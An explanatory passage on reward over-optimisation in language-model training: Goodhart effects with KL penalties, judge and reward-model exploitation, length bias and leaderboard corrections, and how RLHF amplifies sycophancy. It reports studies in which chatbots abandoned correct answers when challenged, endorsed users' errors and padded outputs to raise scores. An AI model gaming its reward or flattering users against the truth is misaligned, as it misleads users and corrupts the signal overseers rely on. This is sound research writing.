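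Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee good results if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. If enormous undeserved scores are rare but not astronomically rare, the policy can greatly raise its average score by producing outputs that earn them slightly more often, while its KL divergence from the original model barely increases.

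Suppose one response in a million gets an undeserved score above 1,000, and one in a trillion gets an undeserved score above a million. Raising the share above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 points or more to the average score and increases the KL divergence by about 0.08 nats. Raising the share above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much to the average but increases the divergence by only 0.00015 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the tail were exponential, with each extra point of undeserved score making a response about 2.7 times rarer, either change would increase the divergence by about 10 nats, so the KL penalty would be effective.

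In the example, the policy gives the same answers as the starting model at least 99% of the time, and nonsense otherwise. Its reward is very high, but its users are no better off than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. However, they also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, loosening the penalty lets quality rise without limit.

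To test whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of sampled texts. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, with one ambiguous case. The researchers also searched for texts that the larger model would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 points.

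Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In their example, a scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. If the noise is large enough, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. Selecting harder then brings quality back to average, even though the noise has a light tail and no overall bias. This explanation seems plausible for reward models, which may well be least reliable about answers that look good without being good. Kwa and colleagues allow for other explanations, including that a better search would have found heavy tails.

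### The gold model is not a person

Gao and colleagues used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as one of their test prompts. From ten samples, their fairly small proxy model picked the correct answer, "A sponge". From 100 it picked a remark about tornadoes, and from 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes being a structural vulnerability. The gold model, which was the experiment's standard for answer quality, scored the pothole sentence at 0.55 and the correct answer at 0.48.

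Gao and colleagues warn that single questions are much noisier than averages, so the riddle is weak evidence about the curves. It does illustrate that the gold model is itself a proxy. If human raters are misled by answers that only appear to meet their needs, the gold model's score will stay high while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work. Their estimate of over-optimisation is probably too low, since the gold model cannot measure this part of the problem.

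The gold model also gave perfectly consistent labels, which people never do, but this seems to matter less. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of their labels, peak quality still grew with more data in much the same way, although the fit was a little looser.

The exact formulas are based on one set of prompts, one family of models and mostly default training settings. Gao and colleagues report similar-looking curves in the WebGPT environment, and human ratings of OpenAI's earlier summaries also rose and then fell as optimisation increased. There is good reason to expect the same general shape elsewhere, but much less reason to expect the same values of $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for models that can.

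### Newer training methods

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. The most popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the ideal policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and solves it for the reward. Up to a constant that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, this gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

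Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model yields a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With loose penalties, most models did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same comparisons cannot be the cause of the decline. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less prone to the decline than the smallest, with 1 billion.

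Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. But a quadratic in $d$, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so this experiment gives no particular reason to prefer the logarithm.

Other developers ask a language model to judge which of two responses is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on creative writing. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories served as the gold standard. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories, yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak score by that standard.

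The researchers reported quality as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. On average, policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while policies trained by other judges lost 60. In one comparison, a policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 but ended at 501, below the final rating of 542 for a policy whose judge had received no special training. Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test could therefore easily choose the worse one to train on.

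It is less clear that the verdict-only judges produce better stories. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge from the same family, so it may share their biases. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to choose between the two sets of stories, it picked the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, barely more than half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's best policy began with the same line, which a human reader would soon tire of, whatever the gold score.

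Over-optimisation can also affect questions with a definite answer if a model does the marking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge school mathematics but have had no special training to do so. The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions rather than clever tricks.

### Remedies

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy closer to its starting point without improving the gold score at that distance. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty is still useful, but it can be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with a verdict-only judge, and the weakest gave the highest gold rating, about 1,120 compared with under 400 for the strongest. Those policies had evidently not reached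 the point where further optimisation does harm.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation should stop, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The argument is too strong as a claim about every setting, because Gao and colleagues predicted part of a curve before measuring it, though they could do so only because they had gold scores to fit. The peak also varies with the size of the policy. With the same reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training, at about step 460. In practice, a developer has to keep collecting fresh human judgements during training and stop when they become less favourable.

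Other remedies are meant to improve the reward itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists estimating the reward model's uncertainty, retraining it, merging several models into one, and separating out the parts of the score that policies exploit. Correcting one known bias may not be enough. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, quality still fell at high KL.

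An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes, because a bad response then scores well only if all of them overrate it. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, which an ensemble doesn't correct. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

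Retraining deals more directly with unfamiliar responses. Developers collect comparisons of the current policy's output, fit a new reward model and optimise again. If each round covers an equal share of the total distance $d$, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that $k$ rounds add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, so the fourth round would add less than half as much as the second.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than training only on the newest ones. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was also safer than continuing from the latest policy, which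 often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Every version still showed a little over-optimisation after four rounds. Because the gold model supplied the new labels each time, the experiment could not test what happens when raters prefer the worse answer.

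## Length as a stand-in for quality and engagement

Suppose a company measures how much people engage with its chatbot by counting the tokens in each conversation. A user asks how to stop a spreadsheet from turning part numbers into dates. One version tells the user in 80 tokens to format the column as text before pasting, which solves the problem. Another version first explains how spreadsheets store dates, suggests a setting that doesn't help, apologises, and gives the same instruction in the fifth turn, after 900 tokens. The second conversation scores more than eleven times as high.

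Token count is a proxy for engagement, which is itself a proxy for usefulness, and either link can fail without the other. A chatbot may write pages that nobody reads, which raises the token count but not engagement. Or a user may read every word of a useless answer because none of the suggested fixes has worked yet. Even when both links hold fairly well, the combined link is weak. If tokens correlate with engagement at 0.7, engagement correlates with usefulness at 0.7, and nothing else connects tokens to usefulness, then in a simple linear model tokens correlate with usefulness at only 0.49.

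Token counts are also unusually easy to raise, because the chatbot writes most of the tokens. Return visits at least depend on what users do, though they too can rise for bad reasons.

A developer doesn't have to reward length on purpose, however. Training on preference comparisons can do it by accident.

### How a reward model learns length

A longer answer is often more complete because it has room for an exception or a worked example. Raters, such as OpenAI's summarisation contractors, therefore sometimes have good reason to favour length. They may also take it as a sign of effort.

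Length is much easier to detect than completeness, so a reward model can predict many of the raters' choices by rewarding length itself. This tendency to score longer responses higher than their content deserves is called length bias.

Suppose a reward model scores the content of two answers to the same question perfectly but adds a bonus of 0.005 points per token. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B gives the same facts but is slightly worse because it adds some background and repeats the conclusion.

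| | Tokens | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| B | 300 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

On quality alone, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 62% chance of beating B. With the bonus, B wins 65% of the time. A policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained to the optimum with $\beta = 0.2$ gives B about 95% of the time. An extra token raises the score whenever it lowers quality by less than 0.005 points, so training favours padding until each added token lowers quality by more than that.

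### How much of the improvement was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in models with 7 billion parameters, using RLHF on three collections of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, with prompts designed to make one worse.

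To isolate the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 points among answers of similar length.

| Comparisons | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Pairs where the longer answer won |
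|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63.1% |

The 2% figure is unreliable because answers from before and after training overlapped little in length, leaving few to compare. A stronger KL penalty kept the WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens on average, and the share rose to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack did better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

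Singhal and colleagues then threw away the learned reward model and trained on length alone, using the reward

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer hits a target of $L$ tokens and doesn't depend on its content at all. A panel of language models, simulating human raters, compared the results with the model from before reinforcement learning.

| Comparisons | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight samples |
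|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did about as well as a formula that counts tokens. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated raters may also like long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave answers of 141 tokens that won only 48% of the time, while training on length gave answers of 118 tokens that won 56% of the time.

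Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler would move the policy far from its starting point, so the easiest way to write more is to add description. When they removed the penalty, the answers got longer but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. So with the penalty in place, even a proxy as crude as length seems to have improved the answers a little. It is more worrying that the learned reward model added so little to that improvement.

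Raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often, in 55.7% of pairs. A reward model that used only length could match that rate by scoring the longer answer just 0.23 points higher. But an optimiser can exploit even a small bonus for length, because it favours longer answers on every prompt. The actual WebGPT reward model had learned a much stronger preference, with a correlation of 0.72 between score and length among answers to the same question. It agreed with the raters on 61.5% of pairs, about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

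One remedy is to balance the comparisons by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the trained policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before RLHF, and beat the standard version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the resulting reward model was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, and the policy did worse than the standard one.

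Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason in how the reward models learned. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed close to zero throughout training, so the models had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the models had mostly scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the pairs they got confidently wrong. Balancing the data evens out how often the longer answer is preferred, but it doesn't make other features easier to learn.

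The researchers also tried a remedy that required fewer resources. They added pairs in which the losing answer was a reply to a different question, so that length could not reliably predict the winner. This reduced the correlation with length on all three collections without lowering accuracy, but the resulting policy beat the standard one only on Stack.

### Correcting chatbot rankings for length

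Length bias also affects the tests that developers use to compare finished models. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports how often the new model wins. Its creators at first left length uncorrected because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could raise their scores considerably by making models more verbose.

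Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the instructions to the model. They asked it either to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model (win rate, original → corrected) | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
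| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

Changing a sentence in the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were nearly tied under the standard prompt, so either could have led by more than seven points if its prompt alone had asked for detail.

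The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(\text{scaled length difference}) + \text{instruction}\big).$$

The first term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the last allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

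After the correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 1.6 points when asked for detail. It still lost about eight when asked for brevity, perhaps because some of the concise answers left out something useful. The ranking also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human users' votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with so few models the improvement could be partly luck (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge favoured length more than Arena's users did.

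A developer could also game a corrected score by cutting short the model's answers to questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, adopted a similar method a few months later. *Does style matter?* (2024) adds answer length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one.

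Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit difference in scaled length therefore turns an even match into roughly 56 to 44. After correction for both length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting affected some models' rankings more than the coefficients suggest, since correcting for length alone would have moved GPT-4o mini only to 8th.

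Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style has a different effect on answers that use web search, so the search ranking has been shown without style control by default since August 2025. In May 2026 Arena found from a new set of votes that users also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, and it corrected for both biases.

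### Longer answers often contain more

These corrections assume that length is separate from quality, which is only partly true. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. If models that reason through a problem write more and also get more answers right, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of reasoning to length, and the correction will lower those models' scores for reasoning that improved their answers.

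*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) defends length more directly. It splits an answer's chance of winning into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does, and argues that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. This is a fair objection to treating every preference for length as a mistake. But the paper measures information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict. An irrelevant anecdote is also hard to predict, so an answer with more information in this sense isn't necessarily more useful.

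Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) provide better evidence that length can help. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, they asked eight models about 28 contested topics, such as capital punishment, under word limits from 50 to 1,000. They then checked the answers against a professional debater's list of the main arguments on each side. Every model made more of these arguments as the limit rose, although none covered more than 58.4% of them even at 1,000 words. A rater who wanted a full account of the debate would be right to prefer the longer answers.

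Longer answers can be more accurate, but only up to a point. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested eleven models on questions about images and sorted each model's answers into fifths by length. When the models received all the evidence at once, accuracy rose from 55.8% in the shortest fifth to 58.9% in the middle one, then dropped to 40.8% in the longest. When the evidence arrived over several turns, accuracy fell steadily with length. Harder questions tend to draw longer answers, which may partly explain the drop among the longest ones. The paper advises developers not to make answers uniformly longer or shorter.

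A 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), also gives direct evidence of judges rewarding length without content. The study used maths questions that already stated the answer. Models trained with RLHF still wrote out long calculations, which sometimes introduced errors. As a judge, GPT-4 systematically preferred the long answers, even when they were wrong and a short alternative was right.

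The length of an answer is a useful sign of its quality in ordinary use, but becomes less useful when developers train on it. Singhal and colleagues found that most of the extra reward in their experiments came with extra length, but they did not measure how many of the added tokens were useful. Their results show only that the reward did not distinguish useful length from padding.

### When the judge prefers short answers

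A preference for length is not inevitable. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, November 2026) reports a case where training drastically shortened the output. Qian wanted to make a small model's Chinese essays sound less machine-written. The model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, wrote eight essays for each prompt. Another language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged pairs of these essays twice, with the order swapped the second time. Qian then used the pairs on which both verdicts agreed as training data for DPO.

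The first run used 89 pairs. In the judge's comparisons, the new essays had a win rate of 83% against the old ones, counting ties as half, and the model stopped repeating itself. But the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 151, although the prompts asked for about 300. When Qian retrained on 240 pairs, the median fell to 75 characters.

The model wrote short essays because the judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the agreed pairs. DPO makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one, so it trained the model to stop early. Balancing the lengths across the whole dataset didn't help. Even when Qian used only pairs whose lengths were within 30 characters of each other, the essays came out short, because a conversational style tends to be brief.

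Qian partly fixed this by adding the ordinary next-word objective on the chosen essays, much as the Salesforce researchers had mixed imitation with ROUGE. Weighting this objective heavily restored the length but erased the improvement in style, while a lighter weight kept the improvement and restored some of the length. Qian gives two figures for the final median length, 156 and 213 characters, both well short of 300.

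The judge may have had good reason to prefer shorter essays. The original model repeated itself, so a shorter essay was probably less repetitive, just as a longer answer is often more complete. Either way, the model learned the easy feature, brevity, and took it too far. The experiment used one judge, one tiny model and one kind of essay, so it can't establish how common the problem is. It does show the problem from cause to effect, since Qian measured the bias toward shorter essays in the data and then the collapse it produced.

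Reward models differ in the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics. Each question had a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, plus a wordy version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct solution over the incorrect one when their lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct one when it was wordy. The classic bias toward longer answers happened to produce the right answer in this test.

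Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and picked the correct solution less often when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity. Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long correct one. The researchers reduced the bias in both directions by removing the component of each model's internal activations that distinguished wordy solutions from concise ones, though correcting a single feature can also shift a bias elsewhere.

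### How verbose current models are

Borisov and colleagues measured unnecessary length in 76 models, using 304 prompts that need only a short reply. Some prompts ask for a single fact or one line of code, and others are so vague that the model should reply with a brief clarifying question. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted how many extra characters each model used. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with the planet's name. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave Jupiter's diameter and compared it with other planets.

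GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the briefest overall, with about 23 extra characters on the combined index. GPT-5.2 had 87, and the wordiest models had at least ten times as many as the briefest. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Recent models can also be brief, as GPT-5 typically added fewer than nine characters to a factual answer. Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences to training after pretraining, which is plausible, but comparing finished models can't confirm it.

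Long professional answers show a larger excess. In *Legal Research Bench* (October 2026), expert answers to legal research questions average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320, and only GPT-5.4 mini wrote less than the experts. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words, and most of the extra length in other models' answers was section headings, background law and point-by-point treatment of issues that nobody disputed.

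Asking a model for a different length may not have the effect users expect. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's experiment, all eight models wrote more when told to stay under 1,000 words than when given no limit.

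## How preference comparisons teach a model to agree

Raters can favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's belief or wishes at the expense of truth or sound judgement. A chatbot should still agree with a user who correctly thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia. Agreeing with a user who thinks it is Sydney is sycophantic, unless the chatbot would have given anyone that answer out of ignorance.

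Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. The chatbots also dropped right answers when challenged. GPT-4, for example, correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

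The chatbots' feedback on a piece of work depended on whether the user liked it. Claude 2 called an argument about the colour of the sun "strong" when the user liked it. When the user disliked the same argument, Claude 2 found a "flawed premise" and wrongly denied that sunlight contains all the visible colours. So sycophancy can produce unfair criticism as well as praise for weak work. The chatbots also repeated users' mistakes. Claude 2 could identify John Donne as the author of "Song", but when a user attributed the poem to Sylvia Plath, it discussed the poem as hers.

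### What raters choose

All five chatbots had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

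All else being equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped. An answer that endorses a user's mistake gains from matching the user's beliefs but loses from being untrue, so its chance of winning depends a lot on whether the rater notices the mistake.

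To test this, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply: a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the plain correction 95% of the time. This was partly because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, as ranked by another reward model, while the plain corrections gave no details. The explained corrections did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

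Crowdworkers who could not look anything up usually chose the reply that corrected the misconception and explained the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so they had no mistake of their own to defend. Some could not tell which reply was right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker pattern in three collections of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

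| Comparisons | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Agreed less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Many of the larger gaps occurred where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, for instance, the gap was over 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a simple story in which raters like flattery and models learn to flatter.

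This is a useful correction, but the comparisons may still teach a model to agree. As the researchers note, a model can learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right. They also did not train any models on the data, so they could not measure how much training amplifies a small preference. With WebGPT, the raters' slight preference for longer answers led RLHF to more than double the length.

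### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model's feedback became more biased towards the user's opinion, and it repeated more of users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, those answers repeated fewer mistakes and endorsed fewer wrong suggestions. The chosen answers were still more sycophantic than those the reward model picked when its prompt included an explicit request for truthfulness.

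Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation pushes agreement up and when it pushes it down. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal RLHF policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses. (The paper writes the factor as $e^{\beta r}$, because its $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, equal to one divided by the $\beta$ used here. A value of 0.2 here is 5 in the paper.) The share of responses that agree after training is therefore

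$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}.$$

Subtracting the share before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{r/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses get more weight, on average, than corrections. Training therefore increases agreement if agreeing responses are over-represented among those with high rewards. The same reasoning applies to any other behaviour that $A$ marks, such as using bullet points, and to best-of-n, with its own weights in place of $e^{r/\beta}$. A developer can estimate the right-hand side before training, because it depends only on the starting model and the reward.

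When optimisation is weak, meaning $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If a share $p$ of the starting model's responses agree, and their mean reward is higher than that of the corrections by $\Delta$, the change is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}.$$

So weak pressure increases agreement when agreeing responses have the higher mean reward. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the increase is small if the model almost never endorses the claim.

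Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.4 points above every correction. With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.4/0.2} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the model now agrees about 65% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree with the false claim |
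|---|---|---|
| no training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 93% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.4 points means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 60% of the time. That preference is enough to more than triple the rate of agreement. The KL divergence at $\beta = 0.2$ is only about 0.47 nats, less than that of best-of-4, so a developer who watched only the KL would see nothing unusual. The weak-pressure formula gives 52% here, correctly showing an increase but underestimating its size.

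The odds are multiplied by exactly $e^2$ only because the gap in this example is uniform. With uneven rewards, a few very high scores can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose again that 20% of the starting answers agree, and that each of them scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the rest, which are especially good, score 3. The mean reward favours agreement, and with $\beta = 2$ agreement rises slightly, to 23%. But with stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 0.5$, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement drops to 4%. Similarly, a few brilliantly written endorsements can outweigh corrections that score better on average.

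Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create it. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer.

Averaging log-odds and counting wins can favor different answers. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, yet agreeing answers have a mean reward about 0.09 points lower than corrections, because the tenth must get a very low score to account for its near-certain losses.

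The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may share the misconception. The large gap for Chatbot Arena on invalid moral claims fits this, because its voters write their own prompts. But Chatbot Arena's overall gap is smaller than HH-RLHF's, which doesn't obviously fit, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

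### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate and correct the user. Open reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters then scored the responses.

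The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The largest reward model was no better than the smallest.

The researchers split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and ran best-of-n with a different language model. As $n$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This could explain why optimisation had mixed effects on Claude's answers, since the same reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, even though most prompts tilted towards correction.

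The 30–40% figure is less certain than the match between tilt and direction. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone, and the researchers did not control for length. A reward model might score a response higher because it is encouraging, whether or not it agrees with the user. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. These reward models are small compared with many that companies use, so the share could be quite different for a commercial chatbot.

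### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false claim:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y).$$

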